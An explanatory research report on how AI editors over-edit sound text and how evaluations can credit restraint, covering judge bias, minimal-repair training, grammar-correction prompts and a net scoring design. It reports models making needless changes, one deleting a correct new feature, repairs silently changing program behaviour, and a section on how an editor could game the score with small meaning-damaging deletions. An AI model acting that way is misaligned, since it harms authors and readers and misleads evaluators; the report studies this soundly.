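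The evaluator can ask the judge two questions in separate conversations. The first is which of two versions is better for the readers, with the labels hidden so that they don't influence the answer. The second is whether the edit changed the meaning and, if so, how, with the original labelled because the judge has to know which text it is.

Asking for evidence before a verdict may also help. When Tapwal and colleagues gave their judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts 75% to 85% of the time with the simple prompt, but only 5% to 22% of the time when they had to rely on notes they had written earlier. In the creative writing study, though, asking for evidence first made the judge slightly less consistent when the order changed.

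### Damage one version on purpose

The last check uses pairs of texts in which one version is known to be worse. *BabelJudge* (2026) creates these pairs by deleting a text's final sentences, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names or repeating sentences to make the text longer. In the caretaker's notice, an evaluator could change "nine" to "ten" or repeat the warning about brown water. A judge that prefers the version with the wrong time, or repeatedly prefers padded versions, is unfit to measure harm.

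In tests by Tapwal and colleagues, padding moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the longer summary when the judges had the simple prompt, and 9% to 14% when they had a list of criteria to reason through. With the evidence-first method, it moved at most 2%.

A test of a judge should also include harmless changes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) includes both changes that should reverse a judge's verdict and layout changes that should not. False alarms matter because harmful edits to competent text may be rare. Suppose an editor makes 5 of 100 passages worse, and a judge flags 4 of those 5 but also flags 5% of the other 95. The judge will flag about 9 passages, more than half of them wrongly.

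Crude damage is too easy to spot to stand in for the harm that a fluent editor does. A better test is a small change of meaning, like Kaliutau's change from "some streams" to "all streams", inside a version that sounds more polished:

- *Original*: The water will be off on Thursday from nine until about noon while a plumber replaces the main valve.
- *Polished*: The water supply will be unavailable on Thursday from nine until about noon while a plumber replaces the main valve.
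- *Polished and damaged*: The water supply will be unavailable on Thursday from nine until noon while a plumber replaces the main valve.

The judge compares the original with each of the other two versions in separate conversations. This can reveal a bias toward polished prose, which a judge could have even if order and labels don't affect its choices. If the judge chooses the polished version about as often with the damage as without it, it is responding to the style and missing the damage, and the evaluator should not use that judge.

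## Can models be made to hold back without losing useful repairs?

Instructions and further training can reduce needless edits. Some methods lose almost no repairs and others lose many, depending largely on whether the model learns to tell sound text from faulty text or only to change less. The clearest measurements come from computer programs, because researchers who plant a fault in a working program know the smallest repair and can test whether a model's repair works.

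### Small faults in computer programs

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two faults in each of 400 short Python functions, such as "<" in place of "<=". They kept a function only if it then failed its tests. In 92% of cases, undoing the faults required changing at most two tokens (words, numbers or symbols).

They asked models to fix the functions and measured how far each successful repair went beyond the minimal edit:

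excess change = distance from the faulty program to the model's version − distance from the faulty program to the minimal repair

Each distance is the number of tokens added, removed or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. A score of 0 means the model changed as much as the minimal edit did, and 0.2 means it changed roughly another fifth of the function.

One function needed a one-line change. GPT-5.4 deleted 5 lines and added 60, including input checks and code for handling missing values. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line repair.

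The researchers used two prompts. One asked the model to fix and complete the function, and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows how this clause affected some of the models without extended reasoning.

| Model | Repairs that passed the tests | Excess change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% → 93.2% | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% → 91.2% | 0.08 → 0.05 |
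| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% → 88.0% | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% → 83.5% | 0.30 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% → 77.0% | 0.28 → 0.21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% → 78.2% | 0.33 → 0.29 |

Across 50 combinations of model and setting, the clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%. The pass rate rose in 40 of the 50 combinations. On average, then, models held back without losing repairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the clause leads a model to preserve the existing code when it would otherwise try to improve it. A long rewrite also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Extended reasoning and larger models did not reliably reduce the excess.

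Stricter instructions also worked. For Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines cut the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 and left the pass rate at 79%. Telling the model to locate the bug before fixing it left more excess, 0.050, but raised the pass rate to 81%. The difference is only about nine functions in 400, but it fits research on human revisers, which found that experts did better partly because they diagnosed a problem before changing anything.

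### Learning to make small repairs

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make minimal edits, and then tested it on 20 kinds of fault that it had not met in training. They compared four methods:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce the known minimal repair.
- *Fine-tuning on its own repairs* uses the smallest of the model's own successful attempts.
- *Preference training* shows the model its smallest and largest successful attempts and trains it to favour the smallest.
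- *Reinforcement learning* has the model write 16 repairs for each program and rewards the better ones.

In reinforcement learning, a repair that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess change, and one that failed received −0.2. A working repair with excess change above 0.3 therefore received a lower reward than one that failed.

| Training method | Familiar faults repaired | New faults repaired | Excess change on new faults |
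|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuning on its own repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.11 |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.05 |

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to reverse particular kinds of damage, which helped little with other kinds. It also cut the model's score on a separate test of general programming ability from 32.6% to 17.7%. After reinforcement learning, the score was 33.2%. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier findings that models tend to memorise narrow examples in supervised training and keep more of their general skill in reinforcement learning.

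The table suggests a more specific explanation, that training on the model's own attempts helps preserve its ability to repair faults. The three methods that did this all repaired about 78% of the new faults, and the repair rate collapsed only when the model was trained to copy someone else's repairs. Reinforcement learning stood out for its smaller edits. But training on the model's own attempts is not always enough. When the researchers planted exactly one fault in each program, the untrained model repaired 74.5%. Preference training reduced this to 64.0%, while reinforcement learning kept it at 75.3% and cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024.

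The trained model also made smaller edits when fixing real bugs in Java, a different programming language. It changed 35 tokens per repair on average, down from 52, and its success rate fell slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. With so few successes, this is weak evidence that a model can make smaller edits on harder problems without solving fewer of them.

### What carries over to prose

Researchers can plant a fault in prose as easily as in a program. The caretaker's notice asks residents to fill a kettle or a jug "the night before". If an evaluator changes this to "the night after", the minimal edit changes one word back. An editor who writes "on Wednesday evening" instead also repairs the fault, and some residents may find that wording clearer. But the editor has changed three of the sentence's 11 tokens, counting the full stop, when one change was enough, so the excess is 2 ÷ 11, or 0.18. The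 formula would rate this good repair about as badly as the average model's repair under the plain prompt.

The same problem occurs in code, but less often. An annotator checked 100 successful repairs with a high excess and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternatives and 4 were unclear. Prose usually allows many more valid alternatives, so an evaluator would have to check far more of them by hand.

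Prose also lacks the tests that, in code, separate working repairs from broken ones before anyone measures their size. Even with tests, GPT-5.5 labelled 35% of the most excessive successful repairs as changing what the function returned or did, and those changes passed because no test covered them.

*TeXFix-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on repairing documents whose source code would not compile into a finished page. Between 13.6% and 18.5% of the repairs that compiled had materially altered the document's text. A test that checks only whether the code compiles would miss these changes.

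One substitute for tests is to measure how close the repaired text is to the undamaged original, as in the experiment with the dolphin texts. Robinson (2026), in *Causal Edit Serialization*, did this after randomly inserting, deleting, replacing and moving pieces of ordinary text. The largest of the small models trained for the study brought 53% of the damaged passages closer to the original but restored only 5% exactly. Robinson acknowledges that the original may not be the only acceptable version. Random damage also doesn't closely resemble the faults in competent writing.

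The programming study also has no harm rate, because every function in it had a fault. It gives a repair rate and shows how much models changed around a repair, but not whether they would have left a sound function alone.

The effect of the instruction seems to carry over, since asking models to preserve the author's voice also reduced the shift in style in *Voice Under Revision*. But a standard measure of vocabulary variety still rose by 35% in those stories, and nobody checked whether the models also made fewer improvements.

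### Naming the errors a model may correct

Grammar-correction datasets can be used to count both useful repairs and unnecessary changes, because human annotators have marked which changes each text needs. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* compares five prompts on 4,384 sentences, mostly by learners of English. The simplest is an instruction to fix all grammatical and spelling errors. The other four are instructions to make the smallest possible edits, without paraphrasing or changing the style. Some also include eight worked examples, a list of 25 types of error the model may correct (such as wrong prepositions or missing commas), or both.

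We can calculate from the study's precision and recall how many of a model's edits matched the annotators' corrections and how many did not. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's edits for every 100 corrections the annotators made.

| Prompt | Matching edits | Other edits |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all errors | 51 | 38 |
| Minimal edits | 31 | 13 |
| Minimal edits, with error types | 34 | 16 |
| Minimal edits, with examples | 41 | 21 |
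| Minimal edits, with examples and error types | 41 | 21 |

Asking for minimal edits removed 25 unmatched edits but also 20 that the annotators had wanted. Worked examples restored about half of those 20, along with 8 of the unmatched edits. Adding the list of error types to the examples made almost no difference for this model. It helped Gemini 3.1 Pro but lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and the three smaller commercial models, so naming the permitted errors does not reliably reduce over-editing. The last column includes some valid corrections that the annotators had not chosen.

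Larger batches had a bigger effect. The researchers kept the longest prompt and varied how many unrelated sentences the model received at once. The next table compares one sentence at a time with batches of 120.

| Model | Sentences left untouched | Matching edits per 100 | Other edits per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% → 81% | 33 → 11 | 27 → 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% → 51% | 52 → 38 | 37 → 20 |
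| GPT-5.4 | 37% → 47% | 48 → 38 | 36 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48% → 51% | 41 → 39 | 21 → 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% → 48% | 36 → 41 | 22 → 22 |

Most of these models made fewer edits that didn't match the annotators' corrections, but they lost nearly as many good corrections. Qwen3-8B left four-fifths of the sentences alone, but it also missed nearly nine in ten of the annotators' corrections. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly changed, making one or two word changes in about 36% of sentences whatever the batch size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception, making more matching edits and no more unmatched ones.

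The researchers suggest that a model reading many sentences at once has less attention for each, so it corrects only the obvious errors. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, large batches reduce over-editing by making the model detect fewer errors, which would work poorly for competent writing, where the remaining faults may be hard to spot. The best balance for the three strongest models was a batch of 15 sentences. An automatic fluency score fell as batches grew, so the models were also leaving more awkward phrases in place.

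The best results came from rewriting the prompt repeatedly. An AI assistant, with some human guidance, proposed one change at a time and kept it only if the overall score rose and results on the targeted type of error improved. The version for Gemini replaced the 25 categories with a plain list of what to fix and what to leave alone, and one of its five examples needed no edit. On separate test sentences, it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's unmatched edits from 24 to 14 for every 100 corrections, while matching edits fell only from 68 to about 66. Some of this gain may come from fitting the prompt to one set of annotators' habits. But the prompt also raised Gemini's score on the older CoNLL-2014 essays. The prompt tuned for Claude slightly lowered both Claude models' scores on those essays.

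### Rewarding human-like edits to arguments

Grammar correction can treat the original wording as mostly right. Ziegenbein and colleagues trained a model for a harder task, making online arguments more appropriate for a discussion. The arguments were abusive, flippant or hard to follow, so many needed substantial changes. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, suggested separate edits that an author could accept or reject one by one. Software then checked each edit in three ways:

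- *Meaning*: the edited sentence must stay close enough to the original, with a threshold based on edits by people.
- *Fluency*: the edit must not make the sentence less grammatical or natural.
- *Pattern*: the sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words must resemble the sequences in a collection of about 173,000 human edits.

An edit counted as human-like only if it passed all three. The reward for a set of suggestions was

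reward = ½ × share of suggestions that are human-like + ½ × appropriateness of the argument after applying only those suggestions

The second part is zero if no suggestion passes, so a model can't earn it by leaving an argument alone. This makes sense when every argument needs work, but it doesn't train the model to recognise an argument that needs none.

The next table shows results on 225 arguments. A classifier judged whether each argument had become appropriate. An unchanged text would have a similarity score of 1.

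| Editor | Human-like suggestions | Arguments made appropriate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54% | 40% | 0.71 |
| Trained for appropriateness only | 32% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Trained with the full reward | 67% | 42% | 0.74 |
| Full reward, after 11 rounds of editing | 38% | 66% | 0.50 |
| Trained without the meaning check | 51% | 67% | 0.55 |

The model trained only for appropriateness fixed more than twice as many arguments as the one trained on the full reward, but kept much less of the original text. The model trained on the full reward made more human-like edits than the untrained model but hardly any more repairs. Part of the increase in human-likeness came from training the model with the same software that measured it. Human raters scored the edits 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness after training and 4.42 before, and only the improvement in fluency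 was statistically significant.

Running the model again on its own edited arguments recovered many of the missing repairs, but the small changes accumulated. The model trained without the meaning check made as many arguments appropriate in one round as this model did in 11, and its versions stayed closer to the originals. An author who compares each round only with the previous one could therefore approve a series of small edits and end up with an argument they never meant to make.

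Even so, when people ranked four versions of each of 100 arguments for overall quality, they put the 11-round version first 82% of the time. These readers apparently thought the arguments needed more than one round of cautious edits. Some changes in meaning may be unavoidable in this task. For example, one writer tells anyone who disagrees to see a psychiatrist, and an editor can't remove the insult without changing the sentence's meaning.

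### Where the lost repairs go

Methods that aim for small edits tend to lose useful repairs. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* found that restricting models to the scope of a human edit halved their gains on weak abstracts. Scoring against too few references can also lead systems to make too few edits.

Another approach is to reward a model for leaving correct sentences alone and penalize it for leaving faulty ones unchanged. *CSRP* (Tian, Zhou and Lan, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that corrects Chinese text. The model gained 2 points for leaving a correct sentence alone and lost 2 for changing it. It lost 3 for leaving a faulty sentence alone and gained 10 for correcting it fully. A partial correction scored higher if it needed fewer changes.

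For every 100 corrections in the reference, this training cut the model's unmatched edits from 38 to 27, while matching edits fell only from 35.8 to 35.6. Some of the improvement came from extra training data, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences cut unmatched edits to 33. The rest came with almost no loss of repairs, so holding back need not mean losing many of them. The model still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors, as it had before, and the result may not extend to faults of emphasis or argument.

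The size of the rewards determines how cautious a system should be. *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) gives 6 points for preserving a correct sentence and 2.1 for a correct repair. Suppose that a system is certain it can repair any fault, that wrong decisions earn nothing, and that *q* is the probability that a sentence is faulty. Editing earns more on average only if

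2.1*q* > 6(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above 74%. Under the rewards that Tian and colleagues used, the same system should edit once *q* is above 24%. These thresholds are only a guide, because Tian and colleagues' training method rescales the rewards for each sentence. Still, a system with the higher threshold would leave alone many sentences that it thought were probably wrong.

Neither threshold is right for every text. A caretaker whose notice gives the wrong day would want an editor to query it on a slight suspicion, but might want near certainty before anyone replaced "brown" with "discoloured". A model that can ask questions could query a doubtful passage instead of changing it or staying silent, but it would get no credit for asking under any of these rewards.

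## How can an evaluation give credit for restraint?

An evaluation can give credit for restraint by comparing every edited text with the original and subtracting the harm an editor does from the good. The following design is this report's own proposal. It combines methods that researchers have mostly tried separately, many of them on computer programs and translations, so it still needs testing as a whole.

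1. Mix passages that independent experts judged sound with passages that have agreed or planted faults.
2. Record the purpose of each text, its readers and the instruction given to the editor.
3. Let the editor return any passage unchanged.
4. Enter the original as a competitor.
5. Have readers compare the versions blind, with ties allowed.
6. Undo the edits one at a time to find out which of them helped.
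7. Check for changes in meaning separately from style.

The evaluator then reports the repair rate and the harm rate side by side, followed by a net score that combines them.

### Sorting sound passages from faulty ones

One expert's opinion is not enough to sort the passages. For *skLEP* (2025), a set of Slovak language tests, a native speaker picked out 30 machine translations as needing correction, but other annotators thought 16 of them needed none. An evaluator who relied on the first speaker would have penalised an editor for leaving those 16 alone. At least two experts should therefore sort the passages independently. Passages they disagree on can form a third group, with results reported separately, because real texts contain many such passages.

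The experts should mark faults rather than rewrite them. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), people correcting machine translations changed some that were already adequate and fluent, while marking errors was less prone to over-editing. The experts should also explain what is wrong at each mark, for example "residents may think 'it' means the washing machine".

Text that someone has already corrected is another source of sound passages. *Reviser* (Diab, 2026) gave small editing models the human-corrected version of a text as if it were a draft. The best of them returned 48% of one collection unchanged, and Qwen2.5-1.5B returned 1%. These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and some of the instructions asked for a paraphrase, which requires changing even a sound sentence. The test is still easy to repeat, as long as the instruction allows the editor to change nothing.

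### Can software find text that needs revision?

Software could do some of the sorting, but it has trouble with nearly finished text. *To Revise or Not to Revise* used about 410,000 versions of claims from Kialo, an online debating site where users revise each other's arguments. The researchers treated a claim's final version as sound and the earlier versions as needing revision. Their best model was right 67.1% of the time, or 68.6% when it was also given the claim being answered, compared with 50% for guessing.

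Accuracy depended on how far a claim was from its final version. One model was right 66% of the time when the faulty version was four revisions away from the final one, but only 57% when it was one revision away. The labels are also uncertain, because the researchers counted a claim as sound if nobody had revised it, and users may have overlooked some claims that needed revision.

The best model flagged about 22% of the sound claims, a rate we calculated from its precision and recall. In a text with 80 sound passages and 20 faulty ones, a detector with the same rates would find 11 of the faults and wrongly flag about 18 sound passages. Current models may do better than these small ones from 2023, but a detector for competent writing needs a very low rate of false alarms.

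Later work uses error detection to limit what an editor changes. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, estimated which words of a machine translation were wrong and used the estimates to guide the correction, which improved results in three language pairs. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, had models predict what changes users would ask for, and withheld predictions that were unlikely to be right. This raised the success rate of the suggestions users would see by 12 to 25 percentage points. However, users may ask for changes to a faultless text, so predicting requests is slightly different from detecting errors.

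The clearest example comes from programming. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked coding agents to review and fix five program changes that were already correct. Working alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When a separate checker reported no violations, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. The checker looked for breaches of definite rules, and prose has few of those, but the result shows that agents can hold back when a reliable check finds nothing to fix.

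### Counting the edits a text still needs

Ma, Qing and colleagues (2024), in *From Model-centered to Human-Centered*, propose a score called Revision Distance. GPT-4 lists the edits it would make to a text, and the score is the number of edits, so lower is better. On 41 writing tasks with no reference, the score agreed with people's choice between two texts 76% of the time. (*To Revise or Not to Revise* uses the same term for the number of revisions between a claim and its final version.)

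The score works only if a model suggests fewer edits to better texts. That may not hold for competent writing, because a model that always finds three things to change would give every good text a score of 3. Each edit also has equal weight, so replacing "brown" with "discoloured" would count as much as restoring a missing "about". The score is also biased if the model that counts the edits has the same preferences as the editor. The list of suggested edits is more useful than the count, because experts can check it for faults they missed when sorting the passages.

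### Making it acceptable to change nothing

An editor may change a sound passage because the instruction implies that something is wrong with it. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 200 reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the program alone, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. The table shows how often two models left the program alone under different instructions.

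| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the program to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the program alone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the models to check first helped only when the instruction also made clear that changing nothing was acceptable. That instruction did not reduce the number of ordinary bugs they fixed, but it made them worse at a third kind of task, in which an earlier repair had failed or was incomplete. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left 77% of those programs unchanged when given only the bug report, and 94% when the instruction mentioned leaving the program alone.

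The mix of passages should therefore include some half-repaired ones. For example, an evaluator could change the day in the caretaker's notice to Friday but leave a later sentence telling residents to fill a kettle on Wednesday evening. An editor who assumes that tidy text is correct will miss the inconsistency.

The evaluator should also test the editor with two instructions, one that says it may return the text unchanged and one that just asks it to improve the text. People often give the second kind. The difference between the results shows how much the editor's restraint depends on explicit permission to leave the text alone.

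### Comparing versions and undoing edits

When an evaluation scores the unedited original alongside the models' edits, the original can beat most or all of them. When *LangMark* tested models on correcting machine translations, only GPT-4o scored better than the uncorrected text. In *Reviser*, no model beat a copy of the input on a set of human revisions. Both studies used automatic scores that compare the output with a human version. Such scores tend to favour editors who change little, so the proposed design uses readers instead.

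A passage the editor leaves unchanged automatically ties with the original. For each changed passage, five readers who know the text's purpose and audience see both versions in random order, without labels. They can choose either version or a tie. If at least four prefer the same version, the edited passage counts as better or worse than the original. Otherwise it counts as neutral. Asking only whether an edit is acceptable would not be enough, because neutral changes can pass, as they do in the fluency check that Ziegenbein and colleagues used.

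Chance can still produce false verdicts. If five readers never used the tie option and picked at random, at least four would agree 38% of the time, and half of those verdicts would be "worse". Evaluators can detect such guessing by including pairs of identical passages, and they can ask a second group of readers to confirm any "worse" verdict.

Edits can improve a passage overall even if one of them is harmful. To find harmful edits, the evaluator undoes one edit at a time and asks readers to compare the result with the fully edited version. If readers prefer the version without the edit, the edit was harmful. The passage still counts as improved in the net score, but the evaluator also reports how many harmful edits the improved passages contain.

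Undoing edits separately can mislead when they depend on each other, as the new sentence about the kitchen tap and the change from "it" to "the tap" did in an earlier example. Readers might rate those versions of the caretaker's notice like this:

| Version | Rating compared with the original |
|---|---|
| New sentence only | +1 |
| "The tap" only | −1 |
| Both edits | +3 |

"The tap" makes the notice worse on its own but improves the finished version, where removing it lowers the rating from +3 to +1.

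*Improving Explainability of Sentence-level Metrics via Edit-level Attribution for Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Vasselli and Watanabe, 2024) compares ways of dividing an automatic score among edits. Its preferred method, the Shapley value, averages an edit's contribution over every order in which the edits could be made. "The tap" contributes −1 if it comes first and +2 if it comes second, so its value is +0.5. The new sentence contributes +1 if it comes first and +4 if it comes second, so its value is +2.5. The two values add up to the total gain of 3.

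The calculation needs a score for every combination of edits, so ten edits require 1,024 versions, too many for readers to judge. Goto and colleagues found that even software becomes impractically slow above 11 edits unless it samples some of the orders. The attributed scores matched labels based on human corrections only about 70% of the time. An evaluator could use them to choose which edits to show to readers, but not as a substitute for the readers' judgments.

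A simpler solution is to treat edits that depend on each other as one edit and undo them together. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) examines whether language models can group such edits when they are next to each other.

### Checking meaning separately

Readers who compare style can easily miss a change in meaning, and so can model judges, especially when much of the surrounding text is new. Kaliutau planted one change in meaning in each of 80 passages, for example by replacing "roughly" with "exactly". Four judges had to say whether the passage still meant the same thing. They saw the change both in the otherwise original passage and in a rewrite that kept the altered sentence word for word. The table shows how often they wrongly approved the passage.

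| Judge | Only the planted change | Inside a rewrite | Same rewrite, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The judges' checklist covered changes in facts, qualifications, negation, frequency, scope and cause. Without it, DeepSeek approved one rewrite even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". Many of the rewrites probably changed the meaning in other ways too, which should have made the judges more likely to reject them.

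A meaning check should therefore show the judge each edit in otherwise original text and also provide a checklist. The checklist may cause false alarms, however. When using it, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed, and Kaliutau did not test the checklist on paraphrases that preserve the meaning.

For longer texts, the evaluator can list the original's claims and look for each one in the edited version. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) does this to find claims that a revision has softened or dropped. When the researchers read 12 claims recorded as dropped, they found one or two still in the revision with different wording, so a person should check any claim recorded as dropped.

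Some changes of meaning matter more than others. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) grades a distorted claim by the smallest repair that would make it faithful to the evidence. From least to most severe, the grades are no repair, adding a caveat, revising a detail, recasting the conclusion and replacing the claim. An evaluator could use the same scale for edits by comparing them with the original text instead of the evidence. Deleting "about" from "about noon" would call for revising a detail, because residents would draw a different conclusion about when they can run a bath.

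In the proposed design, a passage counts as worse if an edit changes its meaning against the author's wishes, even if readers prefer the new version.

### A worked example

Suppose two editors work on the same 100 passages, of which 80 are sound and 20 are faulty. Editor A changes every passage but fails to repair two of the faulty ones. Editor B changes 16 passages, and two of those edits are unsuccessful. For simplicity, assume that the two passages A fails to repair are no worse than before, and that B's two unsuccessful edits are both to sound passages.

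| Result | Editor A | Editor B | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty passages repaired | 18 | 14 | 0 |
| Sound passages improved | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Passages made worse | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral changes | 42 | 1 | 0 |
| Repair rate | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Harm rate | 35% | 1.25% | 0% |

If we count only improvements, A wins by 30 to 14. The net score also counts the other changes:

net score = better − *w* × worse − *c* × neutral

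Here *w* is the weight of a harm relative to an improvement, and *c* is a small penalty for each neutral change, because the author still has to read and check it. If *w* = 1 and *c* = 0, A scores 30 − 28 = 2 and B scores 14 − 1 = 13. Making no edits scores 0.

*SEPAL* (2026) similarly reports repairs and harms side by side, for models that revise their answers after criticism. In the first round, 6.5% of all answers changed from wrong to right and 3.2% from right to wrong. About 73% of the answers were right to begin with, so the models repaired 24% of the wrong answers and spoiled 4% of the right ones. Three more rounds repaired another 1.29% of all answers and spoiled another 0.89%. Those rounds are worthwhile only if spoiling an answer does less than about 1.4 times as much harm as repairing one does good.

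### Who sets the weights

The choice of weights can change which editor wins.

| Weight of harm (*w*) | Charge for a neutral change (*c*) | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 12.95 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −56.1 | 10.95 |

If neutral changes are not penalized, A beats B only if a harm counts for less than about 0.6 of an improvement. A is worse than doing nothing once a harm counts for more than 1.07 improvements, while B remains better than doing nothing until a harm counts for 14.

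Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whom to test for a disease. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains how to weigh the benefit of finding a cancer against the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one cancer treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. This weight depends on the patient's situation and preferences.

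The people who bear the consequences of an edit should set the weight. That usually means the author or client, with advice from readers if a mistake could hurt them. The evaluator can ask them how many passages an editor would have to improve to make up for spoiling one. A caretaker might say three for a hallway notice, and a hospital might say fifty for instructions about medicines. Whoever sets the weight should do so before seeing the results, and should not be the developer of the editor.

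The weights also depend on whether the author will check each edit. If so, some harmful edits will never reach readers, so *w* can be lower. But every neutral change will take up the author's time, so *c* should be higher. If the text will go straight to readers, *w* should be high and *c* can be close to zero.

When the evaluator doesn't know what weight a client would choose, it is best to show the results over a range of weights, as Vickers and colleagues do. Their charts also include treating nobody, which corresponds to leaving the original unedited. B beats both A and the original at every weight from 0.6 to 14, so most clients could choose B without settling on an exact weight.

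The editor should know the weights too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in their instructions, so that a model can work out how sure it needs to be before answering. If neutral changes are ignored, an editor should change a passage only when the probability of improving it is above

*w* ÷ (1 + *w*)

That is 50% when *w* is 1 and 75% when *w* is 3. An editor that can follow such an instruction should make fewer doubtful edits as the stated weight rises, which the evaluator can test by running it with several weights.

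The scores also depend on the proportion of faulty passages. If only 5 of the 100 passages were faulty and the editors' rates stayed the same, A would score about −15 and B about 2 with equal weights. If 50 were faulty, A would score 35 and B about 34. Reporting the rates separately for sound and faulty passages lets clients estimate the score for their own writing.

### Trying to game the score

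An editor that never changes anything has a harm rate of 0%. If the evaluator gave a point for every correct decision, this editor would score 80 out of 100 in the worked example, and more on a better text. The net score gives it 0, the same as the original. An editor therefore earns no points for restraint, but it avoids losing points for harmful edits. The editor that does nothing still rightly beats A when harm has a high weight, but its repair rate of 0% shows that it is useless as an editor.

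Small, damaging changes are harder to catch. Suppose an editor makes 14 good repairs and deletes one qualification, such as "about", from each of 10 sound passages. If readers overlook all the deletions, those edits count as neutral. With a penalty of 0.05 for each, the editor scores 13.5, slightly more than B. If the meaning check catches them, and repairs and damage have equal weight, the score drops to 4. The check therefore has to cover every edit, and the evaluator should plant some one-word changes of meaning to measure how many it misses.

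An editor could also earn a good score by fixing easy faults and ignoring deep ones. Suppose 15 of the 20 faulty passages have surface errors and 5 have structural faults, such as a conclusion that contradicts the argument. An editor who repairs 14 surface errors and no structural faults has the same 70% repair rate as B. The evaluator should report the surface and structural rates separately, here 93% and 0%, to expose the problem. The evaluation should also include some complete texts for readers to rank as wholes, because a badly placed paragraph looks sound by itself.

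Splitting one change into many small ones does not raise the score, because the evaluator counts passages rather than edits. Asking the author a question does not affect the score either, so the evaluator should report useful and needless questions separately.

### Reporting the size of edits

Smaller edits tend to be easier to check. Zhu and colleagues had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of working repairs, each pair for the same program. Where the developers had a clear preference, the repair with less excess change was the easier one to review 95% of the time. An author who wants to check every change would want to know how large an edit is.

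But rewarding small edits would be a mistake. It would favour deleting "about" over reorganising a confusing paragraph, and would favour an editor that repaired nothing. Zhu and colleagues avoid the second problem by measuring edit size only for successful repairs. For a weak editor, the average size then covers only the few faults it fixed, so evaluations have to report the repair rate alongside it.

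An edit can also be too small. *Grounded Revision vs. Prior Injection* (2026), a study of models that amend patent claims, divides the size of each model's amendment by the size of the human's. On one claim, GPT-4o mini's amendment was about a quarter the size of the human's in one test and more than seven times the size in another. The researchers treat these two results as different kinds of failure.

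The net score already penalises needless changes through *c*. Adding a penalty for the size of an edit would penalise a needless rewrite twice and also lower the score for a necessary one.

### How many passages are enough?

One hundred passages are too few to establish whether B is better than A. B leads by 11 points with equal weights, but if A also repaired every passage that B repaired, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points either way. An 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size would require roughly 280 passages. The comparison between B and the original is much clearer, because 14 improvements against 1 harm would be very unlikely by chance.

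Measuring a low harm rate takes an especially large sample. One harm in 80 sound passages is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 7%. Even if B had spoiled none, its true rate could be nearly 4%. An evaluator would need around 2,400 sound passages for each editor to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%. For a high-stakes text, most of the sample should therefore be sound passages.

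Both editors should work on the same passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) explains that comparing models item by item can be several times more powerful than comparing their averages, because it removes differences in difficulty. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

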